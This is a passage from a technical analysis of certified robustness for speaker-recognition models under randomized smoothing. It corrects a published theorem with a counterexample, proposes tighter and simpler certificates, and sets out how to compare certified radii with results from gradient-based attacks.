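### Rivals other than the second-closest speaker

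Theorem 1 is meant to guarantee that $c_1$ remains the closest of all $K$ enrolment vectors to $g(x+\delta)$. The proof in the appendix to the extended version shows only that $g(x+\delta)$ remains closer to $c_1$ than to $c_2$, and does not cover the other speakers.

This would be harmless if the second-closest speaker always gave the smallest radius, but the radius for rival $k$ depends on two things:

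$$\phi_k=\frac12+\frac{\langle g(x),c_1\rangle-\langle g(x),c_k\rangle}{2\,\lVert c_1-c_k\rVert_2}.$$

The numerator is the speaker's lead over the rival. It is smallest for the second-closest speaker. The denominator is larger for a rival whose enrolment vector is far from $c_1$, because a perturbation that moves $g(x)$ can change the lead over such a rival faster. For example:

| Rival | Score $\langle g,c_k\rangle$ | Lead of $c_1$ (score 0.80) | Distance from $c_1$ | $\phi_k$ | Radius |
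|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_2$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.714 | $0.57\sigma$ |
| $c_3$ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.625 | $0.32\sigma$ |

Algorithm 1 would return about $0.57\sigma$, although the proof covers the third speaker only up to $0.32\sigma$.

This shows a gap in the proof, but the theorem could still be true for some other reason. A small counterexample rules that out. Take embeddings with two coordinates and three enrolled speakers:

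$$c_1=(0.28,\,0.96),\qquad c_2=(-0.28,\,0.96),\qquad c_3=(0.28,\,-0.96).$$

Suppose the base model has a single flat boundary at a distance of $0.674\sigma$ from the recording. The embedding is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ on the recording's side of the boundary and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ on the far side, both of length 1. A noisy copy falls on the recording's side with probability $\Phi(0.674)=75\%$, so the smoothed embedding is $g(x)=(0.6,\,0.4)$.

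The closest speaker is $c_1$ and the second closest is $c_2$. Theorem 1 gives $\phi=0.8$ and a radius of $0.84\sigma$. Suppose the recording moves $0.75\sigma$ straight towards the boundary, which is within that radius. Only 47% of the noisy copies then fall on the near side, and the smoothed embedding becomes $(0.6,\,-0.048)$.

| Score for | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.552 | 0.216 | −0.216 |
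| After a perturbation of $0.75\sigma$ | 0.122 | −0.214 | 0.214 |

The system now identifies the third speaker, so Theorem 1 as stated is false when more than two speakers are enrolled. The pairwise radius for $c_3$, $0.52\sigma$, is valid because the decision changes only beyond $0.674\sigma$.

The safe value is the minimum over all rivals:

$$R_{\text{safe}}=\sigma\min_{k\neq1}\Phi^{-1}(\phi_k).$$

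The lemma applies to each rival separately, so within this radius the speaker stays ahead of all of them.

It is hard to judge how much this changes the published radii without recomputing them. If $g(x)$ points exactly along $c_1$, then $\phi_k$ depends only on the cosine between $c_1$ and $c_k$, and the second-closest speaker does give the smallest radius. On any real recording, $g(x)$ will point at least slightly away from $c_1$, because a single recording never exactly matches the average of five others, and the second-closest speaker may then not give the smallest radius. The radius can be greatly overstated only if a rival far from $c_1$ has almost the same score as one close to $c_1$. This seems uncommon for recordings that the system recognises easily, and more likely for noisy or unusual ones.

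### A simpler procedure

Taking the minimum over all rivals also simplifies the algorithm, because the evaluator no longer needs to know which rival is second. A small preliminary batch of noisy copies is enough to guess the closest speaker. The evaluator then runs a fixed number $n$ of new copies, averages their embeddings, and computes a lower bound for every rival at once:

$$\hat\phi_k=\tilde\phi_k-\sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl((K-1)/q\bigr)}{2n}} .$$

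With probability at least $1-q$, all $K-1$ bounds hold simultaneously. When they do, if the smallest $\hat\phi_k$ is above $\frac12$, the guess was right and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\min_k \hat\phi_k)$ is a valid radius. If the guess was wrong, some rival has a true $\phi_k$ of at most $\frac12$, so its bound is also at most $\frac12$ and the procedure abstains.

For $K=1118$, $n=100{,}000$ and a total error of $q=0.001$, the safety margin is 0.0083. In the orthogonal example, the radius is $1.02\sigma$, compared with the $1.03\sigma$ that Algorithm 1 returns without a useful error guarantee. Apart from the preliminary batch, the procedure runs the network no more times than Algorithm 1 does at its maximum, and it adds only one inner product per rival. It also won't abstain merely because the second and third speakers are too close to tell apart, so it may well certify more recordings, though some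 will have a smaller radius.

### One enrolment vector instead of two

Theorem 1 can't certify verification because it needs a second enrolment vector, but the lemma doesn't need one. For a claimed speaker with enrolment vector $c$, the function $h(x)=\frac12+\frac12\langle f(x),c\rangle$ also lies between 0 and 1. Its smoothed version is $\frac12(1+S)$, where $S=\langle g(x),c\rangle$ is the smoothed score. If the system accepts when $S\ge\theta$, the lemma guarantees the same decision for every perturbation smaller than

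$$R=\sigma\,\Bigl|\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Bigl(\frac{1+S}{2}\Bigr)-\Phi^{-1}\!\Bigl(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Bigr)\Bigr| .$$

With a threshold of 0.30, a genuine recording that scores 0.70 would have a radius of $0.65\sigma$, and an impostor's recording that scores 0.10 would have a radius of $0.26\sigma$. In practice, an evaluator would replace $S$ with a lower confidence bound before certifying an acceptance and an upper bound before certifying a rejection. The number of enrolled speakers doesn't affect the error probability, because the evaluator estimates only one score.

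Korzh and colleagues tested only identification, so their results don't show how large these radii would be on real verification trials. The operator would also have to choose $\theta$ from the smoothed scores of clean trials, because averaging over noise shortens the embeddings. Genuine speakers would therefore tend to score lower than with the base model, and the base model's threshold would reject too many of them.

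## What published certificates cover

Korzh and colleagues measured certified accuracy by running Algorithm 1 on speech from VoxCeleb1 and the larger VoxCeleb2, which together have more than 7,000 speakers.

### The VoxCeleb experiments

The test recordings are several drawn at random from each of the 118 speakers in the VoxCeleb2 test set. The default enrolment of 1,118 speakers adds 1,000 other people as wrong candidates. The noise level is $\sigma=0.01$, which is 14 dB below speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.05.

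| Model | Identification accuracy | EER, base model | EER, smoothed model | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 95.0% | 0.34% | 0.89% | about 120 s |
| Pyannote | 88.3% | 1.17% | 1.40% | about 30 s |

Smoothing multiplies ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate (EER) by 2.6 and Pyannote's by 1.2, but both rates stay low enough for a usable system. Joshi and colleagues' purifier, which added a single draw of noise ten times as loud, raised the clean EER of their verification system to 21.29%.

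Korzh and colleagues report certified accuracy only as curves, so a reader can see which method does better but can't cite an exact percentage at a given radius. Small differences between the curves may also be due to chance. If there were five recordings per speaker, the 95% confidence interval for a certified accuracy near 50% would extend about four percentage points either way, and further if results for the same speaker are positively correlated.

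Computing time limits how many models anyone can test this way. Certifying 1,000 recordings one after another would take about 8 hours for Pyannote and 33 hours for ECAPA-TDNN. A model from the Wespeaker toolkit needs about 4,300 seconds per recording, so it would take about 50 days. Korzh and colleagues therefore plotted results for the Wespeaker models using at most 5,000 noisy copies per recording, a twentieth of the default.

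That makes those curves hard to compare with the ones for ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote. Using a twentieth as many copies widens Hoeffding intervals by a factor of $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. Under the interval formula of Pautov and colleagues, the scores of the second- and third-closest speakers would then have to differ by about 0.17, compared with 0.037 at the default. More recordings should therefore go uncertified even if the network is just as robust.

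### How the settings change the result

Korzh and colleagues varied the noise level, the number of copies, the confidence parameter $\alpha$, the number of enrolment recordings, the number of speakers and the length of the audio. Changing $\alpha$ made little difference, but each of the other settings should affect either the radius or how often the algorithm abstains.

As with votes, raising $\sigma$ enlarges the radius for a given $\phi$, but the louder noise lowers $\phi$. Suppose a recording has a $\phi$ of 0.75 at $\sigma=0.01$, 0.65 at 0.02 and 0.55 at 0.05. The radii are then 0.0067, 0.0077 and 0.0063, so the middle noise level gives the largest. A recording that the model recognises only under light noise might get a small radius at 0.01 and none at 0.05. Low noise therefore tends to give higher certified accuracy at small budgets, and louder noise at larger ones. Each value of $\sigma$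 defines a different smoothed model, so an evaluator shouldn't combine the best parts of several curves and report the result as one system's certified accuracy.

Korzh and colleagues tried training ECAPA-TDNN on noisy recordings, which might have kept $\phi$ high at larger $\sigma$, but they saw no significant improvement. They attribute this to the noise already present in its original training. They couldn't fine-tune Pyannote because its developers had trained it for diarization, which divides a recording by speaker.

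More copies narrow the intervals, but Algorithm 1 stops as soon as it can distinguish the three closest speakers, then computes the lower bound on $\phi$ from the copies it has. The safety margin on $\phi$ is 0.0138 after 20,000 copies and 0.0062 after 100,000. A recording that is easy to certify can therefore get a slightly smaller radius than it would with more copies. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that continued sampling could improve the results.

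Averaging more enrolment recordings makes each enrolment vector less variable, which should bring it closer to new recordings of the same speaker. The gain from each added recording should shrink quickly. If recordings vary independently, an average of five varies 45% as much as a single recording, and an average of ten varies 32% as much.

Korzh and colleagues varied the number of enrolled speakers from 118 to 7,323. As more speakers are enrolled, the closest other speaker is likely to sound more like the true one. If the enrolment vectors pointed in random directions in ECAPA-TDNN's 192-dimensional space, and $g(x)$ lay exactly on the true speaker's vector, the typical radius would fall only from about $0.91\sigma$ with 118 speakers to $0.85\sigma$ with 7,323. Real voices cluster by sex, age and accent, so the actual radii are probably smaller.

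Theorem 1 can even return a larger radius after someone else enrols. If a speaker's only rival is $c_3$ from the earlier example, with a lead of 0.35 and a distance of 1.4, the radius is $0.32\sigma$. Enrolling $c_2$, with a lead of 0.30 and a distance of 0.7, raises the reported radius to $0.57\sigma$, because the theorem now uses only $c_2$. But adding a rival can't make the system more robust. Taking the minimum over all rivals keeps the radius at $0.32\sigma$.

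Longer audio sometimes raised certified accuracy. Korzh and colleagues explain that an equally loud perturbation has a larger norm in a longer recording, but the recording also gives a better embedding, which can outweigh this. Their curves measure the budget in L2, however, so the same budget corresponds to a quieter perturbation in a longer clip. From three seconds to five, the average change per sample at a fixed L2 norm falls by 23%, or 2.2 dB. A higher curve for five-second clips may therefore reflect better recognition and not show resistance to louder perturbations.

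### Votes certify more than averaged embeddings

In the same experiments, ordinary vote-based randomized smoothing gave larger radii than Theorem 1 at the default settings. Korzh and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that Theorem 1 significantly outperformed Smoothed Embeddings, but later called the improvement marginal, which fits the formulas better.

Averaging embeddings can certify some recordings that voting can't. The voting certificate in these experiments requires the true speaker to win more than half of the noisy copies. If the true speaker wins 45% and the other votes are spread over hundreds of people, the certificate gives no radius, even though the average embedding may be clearly closest to the true speaker. The two-share formula of Cohen and colleagues can handle this case, but the evaluator must also bound the runner-up's share.

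### How much change the radius allows

The formula gives a rough estimate of how large a perturbation Theorem 1 can cover, even without a table of certified accuracies. In the orthogonal example, the radius was 0.0105 at the default noise level, which is optimistic for a system with more than a thousand speakers.

A three-second recording at an RMS amplitude of 0.05 has an L2 norm of about 11. A perturbation of norm 0.0105 is 60 dB quieter than the recording and changes each sample by about 0.000048 on average, roughly one and a half steps of 16-bit audio. The certificate covers the error from saving the recording in that format, which has an L2 norm of about 0.002, but not a volume increase of 0.01 dB, which multiplies the recording by 1.00115 and so adds a perturbation of norm 0.0126. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the network gives the same answer at the new volume, though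 it almost certainly would.

The voting certificate covers larger perturbations, up to 0.038 at the same noise level, which corresponds to an SNR of 49 dB for the same recording.

Korzh and colleagues note that their certificates don't directly address L-infinity attacks. Dividing an L2 radius by $\sqrt n$, which is 219 for a three-second clip, gives a valid L-infinity radius. The optimistic radius of 0.0105 becomes 0.000048, and the voting radius of 0.038 becomes 0.00017. Jati and colleagues' smallest attack budget was 0.0005, so neither certificate covers attacks that change every sample by that full amount. Korzh and colleagues call the converted radius rather small and cite work suggesting that smoothing can't do much better in this norm.

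### What the certificate leaves open

A certified radius applies to only one recording, so certifying 80% of a test set doesn't guarantee that the system will recognise 80% of future recordings, let alone 80% of each user's recordings. The 118 test speakers are also a fairly unusual group, because most of the speakers the system must distinguish them from come from the part of VoxCeleb that developers use to train speaker models. In a working system, all the enrolled speakers may be new to the network.

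An operator sees only the altered recording, not the clean one the attacker started from. The certificate is still useful at login because distance is symmetric. If the received recording $x'$ has a certified radius of 0.01, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every recording within 0.01 of $x'$, including the original if the attacker stayed within that budget. In that case, the perturbation didn't change the answer, though the answer may have been wrong from the start.

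To get this guarantee, the operator has to deploy the smoothed model. Running 100,000 noisy copies of the recording at every login would be impractical. Using fewer copies only approximates $g(x)$, and the approximation may return a different speaker when two speakers have close scores. The certificate also treats the enrolment vectors as fixed. An attacker who alters a reference recording changes $c_k$, and a certified radius around the test recording does not limit the resulting damage.

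The guarantee covers only added signals. Korzh and colleagues suggest that other mappings and noise distributions could extend it to multiplicative changes, such as changes in volume, and to some other transformations that preserve meaning. They don't expect any of these methods to certify a speaker model against deepfakes. Smoothing over volume would at least remove the odd result above, where an inaudible change falls outside the certificate.

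### Certifying a verification decision

Korzh and colleagues tested their certificate only on identification. The verification radius given earlier, $0.65\sigma$ for a smoothed score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.30, is derived from the Lipschitz lemma and is not one of their results.

Their smoothed EERs do suggest that the approach is workable. At 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN, the smoothed scores still separate genuine speakers from impostors well, so an operator could set a reasonable threshold on them. The lemma then tells the operator which scores are safe at a given budget. A genuine recording stays accepted, and an impostor's stays rejected, if

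$$S_{\text{genuine}}>2\Phi\!\left(t+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1,\qquad S_{\text{impostor}}<2\Phi\!\left(t-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1,\qquad t=\Phi^{-1}\!\Bigl(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Bigr).$$

With a threshold of 0.30, this gives:

| L2 budget | Genuine score must exceed | Impostor score must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $0.25\sigma$ | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.62 | −0.09 |
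| $1\sigma$ | 0.83 | −0.46 |

The evaluator can therefore read certified error rates from the smoothed scores of clean trials, without computing a separate radius for each budget. The scores still need a confidence margin.

Rejecting impostors is harder to certify than accepting genuine speakers. Suppose genuine scores average 0.70 and impostor scores average 0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a budget of $0.5\sigma$, the certificate covers 78% of genuine recordings but only 18% of impostors'. Raising the threshold to 0.40 lowers the genuine share to 52% and raises the impostor share to 58%. An operator who wants certified protection against impersonation would have to give up some certified protection against evasion, even though both thresholds produce very few errors on clean speech.

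Voting should also do better for verification. The system either accepts or rejects each noisy copy, so it is a two-class classifier and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged. The radius is $2.0\sigma$ if 97.7% of the copies of a genuine recording clear the threshold, and $1.0\sigma$ if 84.1% of an impostor's copies miss it. The deployed system would have to take the majority decision over noisy copies, and its ordinary error rates would need measuring again. Voting is probably worth trying before averaging embeddings when certifying a verification system.

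### The same radius can mean different things

Korzh and colleagues add noise to the waveform, but an evaluator could also add it to the features that the front end computes. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) examines how such choices change the meaning of a certificate. They tested a small convolutional network with a log-mel front end on recognising spoken keywords in one-second clips and environmental sounds in five-second clips, but didn't test speaker recognition.

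Each certificate used 10,000 votes and $\alpha=0.001$. Park and colleagues scaled every clip to an RMS amplitude of 1 before adding noise. They report the share of clips that the smoothed model classified correctly with a radius above zero, the median radius, and the equivalent SNR. A lower SNR means the certificate covers a louder perturbation.

| Task | $\sigma$ | Certified with a positive radius | Median radius | Median SNR |
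|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.007996 | 83.98 dB |
| Keywords | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.063972 | 65.92 dB |
| Environmental sounds | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.007996 | 90.97 dB |
| Environmental sounds | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.063972 | 72.91 dB |

Park and colleagues emphasise that the two tasks have the same median radius at $\sigma=0.0025$ but SNRs 7 dB apart, and attribute this to different waveform energies. The difference in energy comes entirely from clip length. The keyword clips and the other sound clips all have an RMS amplitude of 1, so a five-second clip has five times the energy of a one-second clip, a difference of $10\log_{10}5=6.99$ dB.

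The shared radius, $3.198\sigma$, is the largest that 10,000 unanimous votes can certify at $\alpha=0.001$. At least half of the certified clips in each task must have reached this cap, so the median would have been larger with more votes. It therefore can't show which task has the more robust model.

The level of the waveform matters just as much. At $\sigma=0.01$, the noise is 40 dB below a clip with an RMS amplitude of 1, but only 14 dB below speech at 0.05. Park and colleagues and Korzh and colleagues both tested $\sigma=0.01$, yet at these signal levels the noise in the speaker experiments is 26 dB louder relative to the signal. Certified accuracy on keywords barely changed as $\sigma$ rose eightfold, possibly because even the loudest noise in those experiments was 34 dB below the signal.

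### Noise on features, and processing after the noise

Park and colleagues also added noise to the log-mel features. At $\sigma=0.02$, this certified 68.42% of environmental sounds, against 65.53% for noise on the waveform, and 91.59% of keyword clips, against 92.10%. The gain on environmental sounds is about the same size as the reported uncertainty of the waveform result, 2.95 points. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because a $\sigma$ of 0.02 in log-mel units is a different amount of noise from 0.02 on the waveform.

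A certified radius around the features doesn't imply one around the recording. The logarithm is steep near zero, so in a quiet frame a tiny change to the waveform can raise a band's energy from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ and its natural logarithm by 9.2. In a loud frame, the same change would barely affect the logarithm. A feature-space certificate for a speaker model would address attacks such as those of Li and colleagues, who perturbed acoustic features, but it wouldn't protect against someone who submits an altered audio file.

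The last set of tests processed the waveform after adding the noise, by clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 or by rescaling it. Clipping lowered the share of certified clips from 92.25% to 80.05% on keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% on environmental sounds. Park and colleagues also compared the total change to the waveform with the noise they had added, at $\sigma=0.0025$:

| Processing after the noise | Total change ÷ noise, keywords | Total change ÷ noise, environmental sounds |
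|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rescaling to the original RMS amplitude | 0.999985 | 0.999996 |
| Clipping to ±1 | 271.65 | 230.64 |
| Rescaling the peak | 351.03 | 350.61 |

The large ratios seem to come from the amplitude of the recordings and have little to do with the noise. A waveform with an RMS amplitude of 1 has many samples beyond ±1, and clipping cuts them off even without added noise. Multiplying 271.65 by $\sigma$ gives 0.68, so clipping altered the keyword recordings by about 68% of their amplitude. Dividing this distortion by very quiet noise gives a ratio in the hundreds. At $\sigma=0.02$, the same distortion would give a ratio of about 34.

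The peak figures don't match the formula that Park and colleagues print, which restores the clean recording's peak. Noise this quiet hardly changes the peak, so the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 351 fits rescaling to a peak of 1. It corresponds to a change of about 88% of the recording's amplitude, as happens when a waveform whose peak is around eight times its RMS amplitude is scaled down to a peak of 1.

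Clipping changes only the classifier and leaves the certified set of perturbations unchanged. Park and colleagues say this in their analysis, but when discussing their results they write that clipping changes the perturbation set. The evaluator can treat the clipping and the network as one larger classifier, and the theorem then covers every perturbation of the waveform within the radius. This certificate applies to a deployed system that clips its noisy copies in the same way, but a system that skips the clipping needs a separate certificate.

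For speaker recognition, clipping should matter much less than these ratios suggest. The recordings already lie between −1 and 1. If a recording has an RMS amplitude of 0.05 and a peak eight times as high, its loudest sample is at 0.4, so noise with $\sigma=0.01$ would have to exceed 60 standard deviations to push that sample past 1. If the front end first scales each recording to a peak of 1, the noise can push the loudest samples past the limit, but only a small fraction of the 48,000 samples are close enough to it.

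## Comparing empirical and certified results

Korzh and colleagues also attacked the Pyannote model, as the base model $f$ and as the smoothed model $g$. Under attack, both remained far more accurate than the certificate for $g$ guarantees. This gap could arise because the model is robust and the certificate is conservative, or because the model is fragile but the attack was too weak to show it.

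### The attacks on Pyannote

The experiment used three- and five-second clips with Gaussian noise, PGD, and a universal perturbation, which is a single signal that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every recording. Korzh and colleagues computed the smoothed model's prediction by averaging embeddings over noisy copies, but they left out the checks in Algorithm 1, so the model never abstained.

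The plots show accuracy against an "attack level" that has no stated unit and runs from 0 to 1 for PGD and from 0 to 10 for the other two perturbations. The level is probably an L2 norm, because samples lie between −1 and 1 and an L-infinity budget of 10 would make no sense. The certified curves for Pyannote stop at about 0.004 at the default noise level. If the PGD axis is also in L2, the whole certified range falls within the first 0.4% of that axis.

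Above 0.004 the certified accuracy is zero, so the empirical accuracy is higher if even one recording is still recognized correctly under attack. Comparing the two is more informative below 0.004, but the plots are too coarse to show a difference there. Korzh and colleagues call their certificates loose in the first version of the paper. In both versions, they caution that stronger attacks exist and could bring the worst-case accuracy closer to the certified accuracy.

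### How strong the attacks were

Random noise is a very weak attack because hardly any of it points toward the decision boundary. On a three-second clip, noise with an L2 norm of 10 has a standard deviation of only $10/219\approx0.046$ in any one direction. If the boundary is flat, an evaluator should therefore divide the noise's L2 norm by 219 before comparing it with certified radii.

The universal perturbation has to work on every recording, so an attacker who computes a separate one for each recording can do at least as well within the same budget.

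The strength of the remaining attack, PGD, depends on its settings. Neither version of the paper gives the norm, the number of steps, the step size or the loss, and the conference poster by Korzh and colleagues shows only the formula for a single signed step. Anyone repeating the attack would have to look for the settings in the published code. For the smoothed model, the attack's strength also depends on the number of noise draws used to compute each gradient.

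Results on other networks suggest what a competent attack should achieve. Jati and colleagues broke an undefended network with the Carlini-Wagner attack, using perturbations whose L2 norm would be about 0.002 on a clip of ordinary loudness. Bai and colleagues raised the equal error rates of four verification models to around 80% with perturbations of norm at most 0.2. Pyannote may be more robust than these networks, but if the undefended $f$ kept much of its accuracy at an L2 level of 0.2 or more, the first thing to check would be whether the attack was too weak. The certified radii are also about 0.002, so the true gap between empirical and certified results could be much smaller than the plots suggest.

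The scoring rule is ambiguous too. Korzh and colleagues define empirical robust accuracy as the fraction of perturbed recordings that the model recognises correctly, over all sampled perturbations up to a given level. If the model recognised every recording correctly under nine of ten perturbations, averaging over perturbations would give 90%, but counting only recordings recognised under all ten would give 0%. Only the stricter count matches the definition of true robust accuracy.

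### What the gap consists of

Let $A_\infty$ be the accuracy that the same theorem would certify if the evaluator could average over infinitely many noisy copies. For one smoothed model and one budget, the gap is

$$A_{\text{emp}}-A_{\text{cert}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{emp}}-A_{\text{true}})}_{\text{weak attack}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{true}}-A_\infty)}_{\text{loose bound}}+\underbrace{(A_\infty-A_{\text{cert}})}_{\text{finite sampling}} .$$

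Abstentions count toward the sampling term. If the radius accounts for all rival speakers, every term is zero or positive, except for the effect of rare false certificates. If the evaluator attacks $f$ but certifies $g$, there is an additional term, the difference between their empirical accuracies, which can be positive or negative.

Nobody knows $A_{\text{true}}$, so an evaluator can't measure the weakness of the attack and the looseness of the bound separately. A better attack can still show that the original attack's weakness accounts for at least part of the gap, and a tighter proof can show the same for the looseness of the original bound.

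| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Weak attack | Attack the same smoothed model at the same budget with more gradients per step, more steps and more restarts |
| Loose bound | Apply a tighter certificate to the same smoothed model |
| Too few noisy copies | Recompute the radii with ten times as many copies |
| Abstentions | Count them separately, starting at a budget of zero |
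| Different models | Run equally strong attacks on $f$ and $g$ |

### Attacking through the smoothing noise

An attack on $g$ should follow the gradient of the averaged embedding. For a wrong speaker $k$ and the true speaker $y$, the attacker estimates it from $R$ noise draws $u_j$:

$$\nabla_\delta\langle g(x+\delta),\,c_k-c_y\rangle\approx\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}\nabla_\delta\langle f(x+\delta+\sigma u_j),\,c_k-c_y\rangle .$$

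This applies expectation over transformation to the smoothing noise. The margin is linear in the embedding, so the estimate is correct on average for any $R$, but it is noisy when $R$ is small.

After each step, the attacker projects the perturbation back into the L2 ball and draws new noise. It makes sense to target several rival speakers in turn, starting with those that have the smallest certified radius against the true speaker, who aren't always the closest rivals.

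If the smoothed model averages class probabilities, an attack on its cross-entropy loss should average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose two noisy copies give the true speaker probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The smoothed model's probability is 0.5, so its loss is $-\ln0.5\approx0.69$, while the average of the two separate losses is 1.20. An attack on the average loss would give the second copy nine times as much weight as the first, although both count equally in the smoothed model.

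Votes have no useful gradient, so an attacker on a voting model can replace each vote with a probability during the search and count real votes at the end. The attacker can also estimate the gradient from the votes alone, but this takes many draws. For a speaker with half of the votes, the true gradient's length is at most $0.40/\sigma$, while the random error's length after $R$ draws is about $0.5\sqrt{48{,}000}/(\sigma\sqrt R)$. The attacker would need about 75,000 draws per step just to reduce the error's length to the gradient's maximum length.

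An attack that uses gradients through the network takes less time than computing the certificate. If each ECAPA-TDNN certificate takes 120 seconds to evaluate 100,000 copies, each copy takes 1.2 milliseconds. A gradient takes roughly three times as long as a plain evaluation, so 100 steps with 100 draws each would take about 36 seconds. Restarts and extra targets multiply this time, but a serious attack on a few hundred recordings is feasible.

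The evaluator should score the result on fresh noise, because the attack may have exploited the noise samples it used. It also helps to search for the smallest successful perturbation and divide its norm by the certified radius of the same recording. A ratio of 1.2 means that these two bounds on the recording's robustness are close, while a ratio of 50 leaves its robustness uncertain over a wide range. Recordings with large ratios are the best candidates for a longer attack.

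### A tighter bound for the same model

Theorem 1 uses only the average score. Let $h=\frac12+\frac12\langle f,e\rangle$ be the score of one noisy copy against one rival, where $e$ points from the rival's enrolment vector to the true speaker's. The average of $h$ is $\phi$, and the true speaker stays ahead of the rival as long as $\phi$ exceeds ½. An average of 0.65 could come from copies that all score 0.65, or from a mixture in which 65% score 1 and the rest score 0. The theorem has to hold for the mixture too, and a much smaller perturbation can bring the mixture's average down to ½.

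An evaluator can rule the mixture out by measuring how the scores spread. Choose a level $t$ above ½ and let $p_t$ be the share of copies with $h\ge t$. By the Lipschitz lemma, a perturbation of norm $r$ leaves that share at $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_t)-r/\sigma)$ or more. The average score is then at least $t$ times this share, because $h$ is never negative. The speaker therefore stays ahead of the rival within

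$$R_t=\sigma\Bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_t)-\Phi^{-1}\!\Bigl(\frac{1}{2t}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

If all 100,000 copies score at least 0.65, then $p_t$ is at least 0.99993 at $\alpha=0.001$, and the new radius is $3.81\sigma-0.74\sigma=3.07\sigma$. Spreading the error probability over 1,117 rivals lowers this radius only to about $2.9\sigma$. Theorem 1 gives $0.39\sigma$ when all copies score exactly 0.65. If only 98% of copies score at least 0.60 and the average is still 0.65, the new radius is $1.09\sigma$.

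The evaluator has to choose $t$ from a preliminary batch, estimate $p_t$ from new copies, and take the smallest radius over all rivals. Korzh and colleagues did not test this bound. The bound certifies the same averaged embedding as Theorem 1, so any gain over Theorem 1 would show how much of the gap came from the theorem.

Their voting results suggest that the gain could be large. At the default noise level, the voting curves extend to nearly 0.04, about ten times as far as the curves for averaged embeddings. Some of the difference may come from using a different smoothed model. But the base network evidently gives the same answer on almost every noisy copy of some recordings, and Theorem 1 makes little use of that consistency.

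### Gaps that exist before any attack

At a budget of zero there is no attack, so a weak attack can't explain a gap between empirical and certified accuracy. Pyannote's ordinary accuracy was 88.3%, yet in the plots that vary the noise level, $\alpha$ and the number of copies, no certified curve reaches 80% at any radius. Either smoothing made the model less accurate or Algorithm 1 failed to certify many correct answers. Smoothing raised the equal error rate only from 1.17% to 1.40%, so failed certifications probably explain most of the gap. The clean accuracy of $g$ would show how much each contributed.

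The gap is much larger for CAM++ and ERes2Net, two of the models that Korzh and colleagues tested with at most 5,000 copies. Certified accuracy stays below 25% for CAM++ and below 35% for ERes2Net at every radius. Algorithm 1 must often abstain with so few copies, but these networks may also handle noise poorly. Korzh and colleagues planned to fine-tune them on noisy speech, particularly ERes2Net.

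An evaluator could test which explanation is right by running the simpler procedure described earlier, which avoids most of these abstentions, without more noisy copies per recording. If certified accuracy rose sharply, abstentions had been lowering it. If it stayed low, the evaluator should check the network's accuracy under noise.

The safety margin matters less than abstentions. For $\phi=0.65$, the margin reduces the radius from $0.385\sigma$ to $0.369\sigma$ with 100,000 copies and to $0.312\sigma$ with 5,000. Only recordings with $\phi$ very close to ½ lose their certificate.

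### One scale for a three-second clip

The next table converts the main figures for a clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.05. The third column gives the largest L-infinity budget whose perturbations all fit within the L2 norm, and the fourth gives that budget in steps of 16-bit audio.

| | L2 norm | L-infinity budget | 16-bit steps | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the default certified curves for Pyannote | 0.004 | 0.000018 | 0.6 | 69 dB |
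| Favourable case of Theorem 1 | 0.0105 | 0.000048 | 1.6 | 60 dB |
| Smallest attack budget of Joshi and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.0001 | 3.3 | 54 dB |
| Largest voting radius with 100,000 copies | 0.038 | 0.00017 | 5.7 | 49 dB |
| Next attack budget of Joshi and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.001 | 33 | 34 dB |
| End of the PGD axis, if it is in L2 | 1.0 | 0.0046 | 150 | 21 dB |
| Smoothing noise at $\sigma=0.01$ | 2.2 | 0.01 | 328 | 14 dB |

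Even in the favourable case, Theorem 1 doesn't cover all perturbations at the smallest budget that Joshi and colleagues tested. The largest voting radius does, but it is far too small to cover all perturbations at a budget of 0.001, where their attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 2.2%. The perturbation sizes in published attacks and certificates barely overlap, so we can learn little about the model from a large gap between empirical and certified results.

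Smoothing noise at an SNR of 14 dB guarantees robustness to perturbations at an SNR of about 60 dB or higher. The difference of 46 dB is the same for every $\sigma$, because the noise has a norm of $219\sigma$ and the certified radius is $1.05\sigma$. Voting reduces the difference to 35 dB.

To cover an L-infinity budget of 0.001, voting would require $\sigma\approx0.058$ even if every vote agreed, and noise at that level is slightly louder than the speech. Theorem 1 would require $\sigma\approx0.21$. The 40-speaker system of Joshi and colleagues still worked at about that noise level, but their verification system was hardly usable at half of it. Raising $\sigma$ alone is therefore unlikely to extend these certificates to the usual range of attacks.

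### Reporting both results

An evaluator who wants to publish a comparison can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the smoothed model: the noise level, the enrolled speakers, and whether it averages embeddings or counts votes. State the clip length, the waveform scale and the typical RMS amplitude.
2. Measure the accuracy of $f$ and $g$ without an attack.
3. Certify every test recording. Store the answer, the radius and any abstention, and give the total probability of a false certificate per recording.
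4. Attack $g$ on the same recordings in the same norm, with some budgets inside the certified range. Store the smallest successful perturbation for each recording.
5. Check each success on fresh noisy copies. Count the recording as broken only if a confidence bound puts a wrong speaker ahead, and otherwise let it survive.
6. Look for recordings that are both certified and broken at the same budget.
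7. Plot both curves on one logarithmic axis, with a separate mark for zero and a confidence interval for each share.

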